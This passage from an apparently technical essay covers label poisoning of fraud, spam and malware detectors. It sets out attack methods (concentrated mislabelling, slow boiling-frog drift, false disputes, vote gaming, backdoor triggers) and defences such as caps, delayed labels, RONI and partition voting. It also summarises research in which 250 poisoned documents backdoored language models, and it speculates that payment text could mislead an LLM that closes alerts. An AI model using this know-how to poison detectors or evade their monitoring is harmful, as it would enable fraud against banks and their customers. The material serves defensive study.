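| AUC for hidden frauds, firms' own figures only | 0.763 | 0.578 |
| AUC for hidden frauds, with the network | 0.854 | 0.721 |
| Estimated number of hidden frauds (true number 15) | 7.0 | 4.5 |

Even when frauds were missed at random, as the model assumed, its estimate of the total included fewer than half of the hidden frauds. When they were not missed at random, the model's 80% intervals for the miss rate contained the true value in only 2% of runs. The network helped because the hiding depended only on the firms' own figures. An adversary who also controlled the connections could weaken that protection, though controlling connections is probably harder than misreporting a number.

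An adversary tries to choose which frauds are mislabeled rather than leaving the errors random. Suppose 30% of payments in one region are fraudulent, but the adversary gets 80% of those frauds recorded as legitimate. The classifier then learns a fraud probability of 0.06 for that region. A second region, where 10% of payments are fraudulent and all are correctly recorded, scores 0.10, so the riskier region ranks below the safer one. Correcting for a common miss rate multiplies both scores by the same factor, so the order stays wrong.

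Miss rates can also vary between cases without an adversary. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) describes hidden corporate fraud as an error that depends on the individual case and its neighbours in the network. Bourazas and colleagues acknowledge their single miss rate as a limitation and would prefer one that varies with inspection effort.

On the Greek data, the model estimated that the records missed about five violations. The tax authority had independently reinspected two of the six highest-ranked unconfirmed firms and found both in violation. It selected the other four for inspection. This is encouraging, but two firms is a very small sample. The researchers also hid each of the 37 confirmed cases in turn, and the model ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.974. Because inspectors had already found all of these cases, the test doesn't measure how well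 the model ranks violations that inspections tend to miss.

### How measured recall can rise while true recall falls

A bank that wants to know its recall usually divides the frauds its detector caught by all the frauds it knows about. Those are the caught ones plus the missed ones that somebody reported. If the detector catches $C$ frauds and misses $M$, and a share $r$ of the missed ones are reported, then

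$$\text{measured recall} = \frac{C}{C + rM}, \qquad \text{true recall} = \frac{C}{C + M}.$$

The table shows two months at the example bank, before and after a successful attack.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True frauds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 800 | 500 |
| Missed and reported | 50 | 25 |
| Missed and not reported | 150 | 475 |
| **Measured recall** | **94%** | **95%** |
| **True recall** | **80%** | **50%** |

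True recall has dropped by 30 percentage points, yet measured recall has risen slightly. Reports of missed fraud have halved, which also looks like an improvement. Recorded fraud has fallen from 850 cases to 525, and a manager could easily conclude that fraudsters had moved to another bank.

The illusion depends on the reporting rate, which falls here from 25% to 5%. If cardholders had gone on reporting a quarter of the missed frauds, the bank would have received 125 reports and measured a recall of 80%. That is still much too high, but the bank would have seen that something was wrong. An adversary therefore gains twice from frauds that nobody reports, because they enter the training data as legitimate and also drop out of the recall calculation. (The next section covers how an adversary can influence reports and other sources of labels.)

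Other performance figures can mislead for the same reason. A bank normally tests a retrained model on recent records held back from training. If those records contain the same errors, 18% of the payments in the earlier region will have a fraud label, so the poisoned model's estimate of 0.18 will look exactly right and the older model's estimate of 0.30 will look too high. On these labels, 82% of the older model's alerts in the region will seem false, when only 70% are. An operator who compared the two models would probably prefer the poisoned one.

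*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that victims may discover flipped labels through unusual errors in testing. This works only if the test labels are correct, which researchers usually ensure. In the malware study, Dolejš and colleagues could see recall fall to 86% because the test files were separate from the data the attacker could poison. A company that tests on its own contaminated records might not see such a fall.

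Overall accuracy also hides missed fraud when fraud is rare, as the example bank showed earlier, and the same applies to any rare class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) flipped 48 training labels in a system that recognises vehicles by sound. It then misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could cost at most 3 percentage points. (A loss of nearly 3 points should still have been visible. Either other predictions happened to improve, or the original system already misclassified many trucks as something else.)

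### What drift alarms can add

Many operators also use drift alarms, which compare recent scores or alert counts with those from an earlier period and go off when they differ by more than usual. These alarms don't use labels, so wrong labels can't corrupt them directly.

It would probably have caught the poisoning in the malware study. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, the changes in recall and false alarms would have reduced the number of alerts by about 70%. A uniform labelling error should also be visible, because it lowers every score by the same proportion. If a bank always investigates a fixed number of payments, its alert count stays the same, but the lowest score on the list and the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud can still fall. At the example bank, with 10,000 alerts in both months, that share would have dropped from 8% to 5%.

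Concentrated poisoning is much harder to see. When the 100 payments in the region stop triggering alerts, the monthly alert total falls from 10,000 to 9,900. Random variation would move the total by about 100 in a typical month, even if payments were independent. The bank could set a separate alarm for each small group of payments, but with thousands of groups, some alarms would go off every month by chance.

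A boiling-frog attack can also stay below an alarm that compares each week with the last. Slow changes add up when each week is compared with a fixed earlier period, but so do ordinary changes in customers' behaviour. An operator can separate the two by running an old and a new version of the model on the same payments. If both versions receive the same inputs, any difference in the scores comes from the model. This helps only if the old version predates the poisoning.

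Even then, the bank knows only that the model has changed. Lower scores in one region could mean that the model has learned from wrong labels, or that it has correctly learned that the region is now safer. Drift alarms and model comparisons can help the bank decide where to look, but to estimate true recall it must reliably label a random sample of the payments that raised no alert.

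## Who supplies the labels, and how each source can be influenced

A bank gets some of its labels from cardholders and its own investigators, but it labels most payments legitimate because nobody disputed them before the deadline. Spam filters learn from users' reports, and malware detectors learn from verdicts that antivirus companies share. An adversary who wants a false label has to get it through one of these sources.

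| Source | Who can write to it | What an adversary wants recorded | Delay before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card disputes | Any cardholder, honest or not | A genuine purchase as fraud, or no dispute at all | Weeks |
| "Not spam" reports | Anyone with an account, including a stolen one | Spam as legitimate mail | Short, since reports arrive as people read their mail |
| Shared antivirus verdicts | Anyone can submit a file, but only antivirus products judge it | Malware as harmless, or a good file as malware | Days or longer |
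| Alert reviews | Bank staff, and any software that closes alerts for them | Fraud as legitimate | Sometimes the same night |

### False disputes

Visa uses the terms friendly fraud and first-party misuse for disputes over purchases that the cardholder, or someone in the household, did make. Some of these customers lie to get a refund and keep the goods. Others make an honest mistake, such as not recognising the shop's billing name on a statement. In either case, a genuine purchase can enter the detector's training data labelled as fraud.

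Most figures on false disputes come from merchants, who lose money on them and may be quick to call a dispute false. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments or fraud for online merchants. On average, they attributed 17% of fraud disputes to first-party misuse, down from 20% a year earlier. The change in sample may explain some of the fall, because the new survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America, and North American merchants still put the share at 21%. Yet 64% of respondents said first-party misuse was rising, compared with 38% among members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body that helped produce the report.

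Other estimates are much higher. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) describes a survey of more than 250 merchants by a company that sells help with chargebacks. The survey put friendly fraud at 43.8% of all chargebacks, whereas Visa's 17% is a share of fraud disputes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Quartz reports that Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, and Visa says about 75% of disputes in Europe are fraud-related. If that share held worldwide and merchants were right about the 17%, cardholders would have reported roughly 13.5 million genuine purchases as fraud that year.

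False disputes would probably do little harm to a detector if they were spread out. Each month, cardholders at the example bank report 50 missed frauds and would also falsely dispute about 10 of the nearly 990,000 honest payments that raised no alert. By the label-error formula, a region where 1% of payments are fraudulent starts to raise alerts only when about a fifth of its honest payments are labeled as fraud. Ten false disputes could reach that level at a small online shop with 50 customers a month, if the classifier treated the shop as its own region. Visa says that friendly fraud is especially common for digital goods and subscriptions, so false disputes may be somewhat concentrated without anyone planning it.

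The surveys document people who dispute charges to get their money back. It is conjecture that someone might file false disputes to train a bank's model to treat a particular shop's transactions as suspicious.

Merchants can contest a dispute, and 83% of those surveyed submit evidence when they suspect first-party misuse. Under Visa's rules, that evidence can include at least two undisputed payments that are more than 120 days old and have a matching device or IP address. If the merchant wins, the bank can correct the label, provided the outcome reaches the people who maintain the training data.

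But the rule counts an undisputed charge as approved, much as a default label does. If a victim overlooks two small frauds, the merchant might use them months later as evidence against a genuine complaint. The rule also makes merchants a source of labels, and a dishonest merchant could submit false evidence. Both risks are inferences from the rule, and the surveys don't measure them.

### Victims who say nothing

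Scam victims, like victims who don't read their statements, may not report the fraud promptly. They make the payment willingly and may not realise for some time that anything is wrong.

Even when scam victims do complain, the label can depend on the bank's policy. Ciobanu (2026), in *When AI meets fraud*, interviewed Mary Ann Miller, a former bank fraud strategist who now works for an identity-checking company. Miller says that fraud and scams increasingly overlap and that banks are inconsistent about which victims they reimburse. If a bank records as fraud only the cases that it refunds, two banks could give opposite labels to the same scam. (This is one practitioner's view, from someone whose employer sells fraud controls, but it fits the general problem.)

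Miller also describes "account farming", in which criminals open accounts in bulk with stolen or invented identities and use them to receive the proceeds of scams. Payments between two such accounts have no victim who could complain, so they would get the default label "legitimate". In principle, an outside attacker could use these payments to raise their share of the training data, and a small share is what limited the attack on the centroid detector. Miller discusses these accounts as a way to move money, so their use to influence a detector's training is conjecture.

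### Votes that spam is legitimate

Email providers ask users to mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and use the answers to improve their filters. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found spammers exploiting this at a large web mail provider. The spammers used stolen accounts in bulk to send spam and to vote "not spam" on the spam those accounts received. The votes caused the provider to mislabel the spam as legitimate, so the addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer.

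The researchers called this vote gaming. Their detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts in four months of the provider's voting data, so the practice seems to have been large-scale and routine fifteen years ago.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports from inside Google that spammers made at least four large attempts to skew the Gmail filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. They did this by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. This is good evidence that adversaries deliberately attack the labels of a production detector, but Bursztein doesn't report any effect on the filter, so we can't tell whether the attempts succeeded. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, which may have limited the influence of false reports.

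Users can also get legitimate content treated as abusive. In 2017, members of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in the app stores. Bursztein also describes attackers who give fake likes to innocent people's posts, hoping that Google will punish the owners. A reviewer could correctly identify the likes as fake and still wrongly blame the post's owner for them.

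Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in experiments in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. They also used a more focused attack to stop a victim from receiving particular messages. But SpamBayes was a much smaller system than Gmail, where 1% of the training messages would be an enormous number and several other signals would count against the sender.

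### How antivirus verdicts become labels

Malware detectors need millions of labelled files, far more than any company can examine by hand. Many developers therefore rely on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs each submitted file through more than 70 antivirus engines. Anyone can submit a file. The developer then combines the verdicts, usually by calling the file malicious if at least $t$ engines flag it:

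$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_j v_j \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if engine $j$ flags the file and 0 if it doesn't.

There is no standard value of $t$. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues) surveyed 115 research papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, while fifteen required at least five engines. Of the 115 papers, 104 took the verdicts from one moment and ignored later changes.

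Those changes are frequent. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 newly submitted files every day for more than a year. Only about 9% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine throughout. More than half of the changes reversed the next day, and in 15% of the changes the same version of an engine gave different verdicts. *Maat* (2020) reports that almost 85% of the Android apps it studied had at least one verdict change between two dates. Most such changes don't alter the combined label, and Zhu and colleagues found that a sensible threshold makes that label much steadier.

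The date on which a company downloads antivirus verdicts affects the labels, especially for new malware that few engines recognise yet. A company that trains on today's verdicts will record some of this malware as harmless, but waiting means training on older data. Banks face the same choice when they set the length of the dispute window.

A threshold gives the most protection when the engines make mistakes independently. Suppose each of 65 engines has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless file. If the engines are independent, the chance that five or more flag it is about 1 in 2,000. If four engines copy a fifth, that chance rises to at least 1 in 100, because a mistake by the fifth engine produces five votes. Zhu and colleagues found that some groups of engines were strongly correlated.

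Two Russian antivirus companies had demonstrated the copying years earlier. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment in which VirusTotal showed ten harmless files as flagged by Kaspersky. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. The head of Dr.Web, a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test, sending a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and openly describing them as clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of the products did a week later. Both companies were complaining about imitators, but their accounts agree with the later measurements.

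### Good files made to look bad

Someone exploited this trust on a large scale. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers called to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined the code for their printers. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's head of antimalware research, later told Reuters that somebody had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate printer file. Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious, and its software then quarantined the original because the two looked so alike. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad.

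Other companies had similar trouble. AVG's former technology chief said such files came in waves about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions.

The culprit remains unknown. Two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees told Reuters that the company had done it to harm its rivals. Kaspersky denied this and said that a third party had also tricked it, in November 2012, into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files.

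The altered files did contain malicious code, so labeling them "malicious" was defensible. The harm came from how the software generalized from them to similar files. In a recent experiment, Kozák and Jureček found that harmless files altered to look malicious damage a malware detector's training more than malware altered to look harmless.

A later incident is less clear. AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, describes how McAfee researchers noticed many variants of one ransomware program on VirusTotal, produced with a tool that rewrites code automatically. Some of the variants could not run, but antivirus products still classified them as that ransomware. *added VirusTotal case-study*, another write-up of the incident, states that the variants poisoned the data used to train detectors. The reported verdicts don't show that any detector became worse, which would require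 measuring its performance on working files.

### A hidden weakness with every label correct

An attacker can also poison training data through a shared feed without causing any incorrect labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can submit files but cannot influence the antivirus engines that label them.

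The attacker takes harmless programs and gives them the same unusual combination of characteristics, such as particular values in the file's header. The engines correctly label these programs harmless. A detector trained on them learns to treat the combination as strong evidence that a file is safe, and the attacker later adds it to malware. The combination acts as a backdoor trigger, as in the attacks on bank-customer models described earlier, but unlike those attacks, this one doesn't need reversed labels.

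Severi and colleagues tested the idea on EMBER, a public research dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows files for training. The table shows the results for a detector built from decision trees. The researchers counted only malware that the clean detector had caught, so without poisoning every figure in the last column would be 100%.

| What the attacker knows and can change | Poisoned share of training data | Malware with the trigger still caught |
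|---|---|---|
| Knows the model and data, can change any characteristic | 1% | under 3% |
| Can only query the model, can change 17 characteristics | 1% | 45% |
| Knows a fifth of the data and uses a stand-in model, can change 17 characteristics | 1% | about 89% |
| Same as above | 4% | about 60% |

The researchers' own tool could change the 17 characteristics in real Windows programs without breaking the programs. The second row is therefore a better guide than the first to what a capable real attacker could do.

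In the full-knowledge attack, the detector's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and its false-alarm rate barely changed, so a routine performance test would not have revealed the poisoning. An audit of the training labels would also have missed it, because an expert who rechecked all 600,000 would have found the poisoned files correctly labeled. To find the poisoning, an auditor would have to examine malware that got past the trained detector.

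The main practical obstacle is the amount of poison needed. Severi and colleagues say that security companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, so poisoning 1% would take at least 100,000 submissions. An attacker who can generate files automatically may be able to submit that many, but the researchers didn't test whether a company would notice. It is also unknown whether the same method would work on card payments. The fraudster would need a combination of payment details that is rare among honest customers and easy to produce, and would have to make many genuine purchases with it.

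### Investigators and insiders

When an investigator wrongly closes an alert as legitimate, the bank gets a false label that looks more trustworthy than a default label. If the bank retrains daily, the false label can reach the model the same night.

Overload alone can produce many such labels. Suppose the investigators at the example bank fall behind and close a tenth of the 10,000 alerts unread. If those alerts are typical, 80 of the 800 frauds the detector flagged are now labeled legitimate. The share of fraud the bank actually stops falls from 80% to 72%. If cardholders still report a quarter of the frauds that get through, the bank's measured recall falls only from 94% to 91%.

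A dishonest investigator could do more with fewer labels. In the previous section's example, 12 wrong labels a month, or about one in every 800 alerts at the bank, were enough to stop the alerts in one region. A false label can also help a fraudster for longer than letting a single payment through, because it can keep having an effect until it drops out of the training data.

US enforcement cases document several ways in which reviews fail, all of them in money-laundering controls:

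- US Bank acknowledged in a 2018 agreement with the Justice Department that it had capped the number of alerts according to how many staff it had. Activity that would otherwise have raised an alert went unexamined.
- Rabobank's Californian subsidiary pleaded guilty in the same month. It had told staff that customers on a "verified" list needed no further review, even if their transactions raised an alert or their behaviour had changed dramatically.
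- In the case against TD Bank in 2024, prosecutors described a man who moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave its employees gift cards worth over $57,000.

The Rabobank list comes closest to a poisoned label, because a customer who received one favourable verdict remained protected from later scrutiny. However, these cases concerned the banks' legal duties, not what any model had learned from the missing or mistaken reviews.

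Software that reads alerts and closes the ones it classifies as harmless would also become a source of labels. Customers or merchants might be able to influence an AI system based on a language model through text they write, such as a payment reference. The system might also repeat one mistake across every similar alert, whereas a team of twenty people would probably disagree and some would get it right. Such concentrated errors do the most damage to a classifier. Both concerns are conjecture about fraud alerts, and a bank could test them by running the software on cases whose true verdicts are already known.

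### No public case involving a fraud model

There appears to be no public case of someone deliberately degrading a production fraud model through its labels. The closest case is the doctored antivirus files, which harmed detectors in daily use by causing false alarms on good files. The Gmail attackers wanted to cause missed detections, as a fraudster would, but the effect of their attacks is unknown.

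This is not very reassuring. Microsoft learned about the printer files because customers called to complain, and Batchelder had an explanation within about six hours. A bank whose model had learned to overlook one kind of fraud might receive very few calls, and those would look like complaints about ordinary missed fraud. Even a bank that traced the problem to its labels would have little reason to publish the finding.

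## Limiting what enters the training data

A bank can make poisoning harder without first detecting an attack. ANTIDOTE and the Milan team's imitation frauds, both described earlier, make the detector harder to mislead. The bank can also restrict which records enter the training data, how soon they enter, and how much any one record can change the detector.

### Caps on each source

Bursztein advises operators to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. They can limit the number of examples each user contributes, or give each further example from the same user less weight. These limits should work against gradual poisoning. For example, an attacker who supplies 1% of the centroid detector's training data can shift its centre by only about 0.01 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

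Capping the number of records used from each account hurts honest customers who make many payments. If the bank trains on at most 50 transfers a month from any account, it leaves out 99% of the transfers of a company that makes 5,000. The detector then has fewer examples of company payrolls to train on and will probably raise more false alarms on them.

False identities weaken any such cap. Suppose an account's first record has a weight of 1, its second 1/2, its third 1/3, and so on. A hundred records from one account then have a total weight of about 5. The total rises to about 29 if the records are spread evenly over ten accounts, and to 100 if each comes from a different account. Bursztein notes that limits per account or address have encouraged a busy black market in both. Bank accounts are harder to open than email accounts, but the account farming described earlier suggests that criminals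 can get them in bulk. A bank could make false identities more expensive by counting only accounts older than, say, a year, but the detector would then have no examples of how new customers behave.

A cap on each account's share of the whole dataset also does little to protect a small region. In the earlier example, twelve wrong labels stopped all the alerts in a region with 100 payments a month. Twelve accounts with one false label each would pass almost any cap.

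### Why 250 documents can be enough

A recent result on language models makes caps set as a share of the training data seem pointless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns). The larger models were trained on far more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

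The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of all four sizes learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the text. The same was true when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean examples there from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

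Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a different hidden behaviour, in which no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their triggers survive the safety training that companies apply before release.

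The result doesn't carry over directly to gradual poisoning, because clean data don't contain the trigger. Clean documents have no examples of what follows the trigger phrase, so adding more of them can't correct what the model learned from the poisoned ones. By contrast, an adversary who wants a detector to accept slightly larger frauds must use payment amounts that honest customers also use, and those customers' records counteract the poisoning. If an attacker adds 250 ideal poisoning points to the centroid detector's training window, the centre moves by 0.25 radii when the window holds 1,000 points and by 0.00025 radii when it holds a million.

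Theoretical results are similar. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a very small model that they could solve exactly. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many records, a linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, but a model that learns its own features needs one only about three times as strong. Accuracy on clean data barely changes in either case. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general damage by corrupting random parts of language models' training text and measuring how much worse the models became on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, so it shrinks towards zero as clean data dilute the poison.

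The two kinds of result may be consistent if the effect of poison depends on its share of the records that the model treats as alike. For a trigger phrase, that share is close to 100% in a dataset of any size. This doesn't explain why 100 documents failed, but presumably a model also needs a minimum number of examples to learn anything. If so, a cap on total share can limit a broad drift in a fraud detector but not a backdoor built on a rare combination of payment details.

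### Waiting for disputes

Delayed inclusion, such as the dispute window described earlier, holds back new records so that complaints can correct default labels before training. Its benefit depends on how many victims complain.

The example bank misses 200 frauds a month. Suppose 60% of the complaints it will ever get arrive within a week, 90% within 30 days and all of them within 90 days. The table shows how many of the 200 are still labeled "legitimate" when the bank trains on them.

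| Wait | Victims report 25% of missed frauds | Victims report 80% of missed frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 170 | 104 |
| 30 days | 155 | 56 |
| 90 days | 150 | 40 |

With a reporting rate of 25%, waiting 90 days instead of a week corrects only 20 more labels, so the longer wait does little to hinder an adversary who picks victims unlikely to complain.

A delay also slows a boiling-frog attack. If each step must enter the training data before the next can pass, a four-week delay adds about four weeks per step. That gives the operator more time to notice the attack and honest customers more time to change their habits in ways that disrupt it.

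Delaying labels before training slows the detector's response to new fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a lag of even one week made their classifier worse. A bank can reduce this problem by training on confirmed frauds at once and delaying only the default "legitimate" labels, but then its most recent data consist almost entirely of fraud. If an online shop opened last week, its only training records would be frauds, and the detector could learn to flag every payment there. Training on confirmed frauds at once also lets a false dispute into the training data immediately.

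### Rejecting records that make results worse

A bank can also test a record's effect on the model before adding it to the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed such a test in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, alongside their attacks on the SpamBayes filter.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Leaving aside an adjustment for rare words, the score is

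$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w},$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word $w$, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. In the dictionary attack, the adversary sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, and the words' scores rise.

Suppose the filter is trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in ten of the legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. After the attacker adds 101 messages that contain the word and are labeled spam, $s_w$ is about 2% and $h_w$ is 0.2%, so the score rises to 0.91. The same attack raises the score of a common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, only from 0.04 to 0.19. Rare words are easier to shift because few legitimate messages contain them. In the experiments, attack messages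 making up 1% of the training set caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

A cap on the number of messages per sender would not account for the length of the messages in this attack. At 2% of all messages, the attack messages contained at least six times as much text as the whole original dataset. Anthropic similarly points out that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data can make that page longer.

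The test is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each candidate message, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five separate draws and average the results.
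5. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter significantly worse.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

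RONI failed against the focused attack, in which the adversary tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam with words the bid is likely to contain. The harm appears only when the bid arrives, and the 50 validation messages may include nothing like it. A later variant measures the effect on particular targets, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) argues that the defender would have to know the attacker's target.

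The test also evaluates each record separately. In the region with 100 payments, any one of the twelve wrong labels lowers the learned fraud rate only from 0.30 to 0.29, still well above the alert threshold of 0.20, so no alert disappears and the test detects no harm. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found the same weakness in practice with Drebin, an Android malware detector. Both versions of RONI missed most of the poisoned apps that had a small individual effect, and the paper concludes that it is hard to choose a cut-off that gives enough protection.

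The test would also take a bank a lot of computation because, as Paudice and colleagues point out, it requires retraining for every candidate. With a million payments a month and five draws each, the bank would need at least five million small training runs a month. Twenty randomly chosen payments would contain no fraud 98% of the time, so the bank would have to add frauds deliberately. The validation labels must also be free of the poison, or a correctly labelled fraud can look harmful and fail the test.

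Paudice and colleagues' own filter for unusual records, which the Milan team also tried, is much faster. It caught the extreme points that standard attack algorithms generate. Flipped labels did less damage to an unprotected model than those points did, but were much harder to filter out.

Testing the whole retrained model measures the combined effect of records that are individually harmless. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that a new model must classify correctly before launch. Somebody has to label this set carefully and keep it current. It reveals the twelve wrong labels only if it contains frauds from that region.

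### Voting among separately trained models

Each of these tests can miss poison designed to pass it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead limits how many models a poisoned record can affect. The method divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. Each record's assignment to a part depends only on its contents, so adding or deleting one record affects one model and changes at most one vote.

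Suppose 25 models vote on a payment, and 18 call it fraud while 7 call it legitimate. If an adversary adds five records to the training data, at worst five models switch sides, and the vote is 13 to 12 for fraud. A sixth record could reverse the verdict. With two possible verdicts and an odd number of models, the number of additions or deletions that can't change the outcome is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

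where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winning and losing verdicts, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here that is $\lfloor 11/2 \rfloor = 5$.

An altered record may move to a different part, so that one model loses a record and another gains one. Each alteration therefore counts as two changes, and the guarantee in the example covers only two altered records. If the calculation that assigns records to parts ignores the label, a relabelled record stays in the same part, and the guarantee covers five changed labels.

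This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned records contain. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without the poison. But it only ensures that the poison doesn't change the verdict, which may already have been wrong.

Accuracy falls because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of additions or deletions to the training data that can't change the predicted class for at least half of the test images.

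| Images | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

On the two harder tasks, using more models worsened both the guarantee and the accuracy, because the individual models became too weak to agree.

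The defence loses much less accuracy if the adversary can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It would work better against false disputes or dishonest reviews than against near-threshold payments, where the fraudster supplies the payment as well as getting it labelled.

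This defence is difficult to apply to fraud because fraud is so rare. To tolerate 114 added records, roughly the most that an attacker with limited knowledge got accepted in the Milan simulations, a bank would need at least 228 models that all gave the same answer. At the example bank, each model would have about four frauds a month to train on. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) may ease this problem. It uses details of the individual models to prove stronger guarantees against changed labels with the data split into far fewer parts, though its exact method applies only to very wide neural networks.

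Splitting the training data into only a few parts and training a model on each gives little protection without a proof that the verdict will hold. Yang and colleagues tested a five-part split and several filters against their attack on malware detectors. No defence consistently stopped the attack, and most left its success rate close to the original 92%. A vote among five models can guarantee a verdict against at most two added records, and this attack used far more.

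A bank could assign whole accounts to parts instead of single payments. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to any kind of object, as long as changing one object doesn't move another to a different part. In the 25-model example, five added accounts then could not reverse the verdict, however many payments each one made. This works like a cap on each account, and false identities weaken it in the same way. Features shared between accounts would also break the guarantee. If the detector uses the number of recent frauds at a shop, for example, one account's false label changes the training data of every model trained on payments from that shop.

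### Keeping a history of every label

None of these measures stops an investigator from entering a false verdict. To guard against this, the bank needs to know where each label came from. A useful record would include who or what assigned the label and when, whether it rests on an investigation, a dispute or the default rule, and any earlier verdict it replaced. The bank could then give default labels less weight than examined ones. If it later discovered a dishonest investigator, or a faulty version of the software that closes alerts, it could find every label from that source.

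The bank can also require a second person to approve any change from "fraud" to "legitimate". Such changes are probably rare enough that this would add little work, and the rule stops one employee from quietly clearing a confirmed fraud. But it doesn't cover alerts that an investigator closes as legitimate at the first review. Requiring a second signature on those closures too would add 9,200 reviews a month at the example bank. Checking a random 5% of them would add 460, with a 46% chance of including at least one of twelve false closures. Two colluding employees could defeat a second signature.

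Versioned data means keeping an exact copy of the training set and model from each retraining. A bank can then score the same known fraud with each stored model and see when the score fell, though the copies take storage and privacy rules may limit how long the bank can keep customers' records. Rollback means restoring an earlier version, which Kloft and Laskov proposed doing when false alarms rise too far. Bursztein also advises having a tested way to delay or halt a system's processing while its operators investigate.

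Rollback alone is a poor remedy for slow poisoning. If an investigator began entering false verdicts in January and the bank finds out in June, the December model is clean but was not trained on any of the new fraud since then. With a full label history, the bank can keep the recent data, remove that investigator's verdicts and retrain on the rest. It would also lose the investigator's correct verdicts unless someone reviewed the cases again. The bank would also have to recalculate any customer profiles that relied on the false verdicts.

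## Designing a blind audit sample

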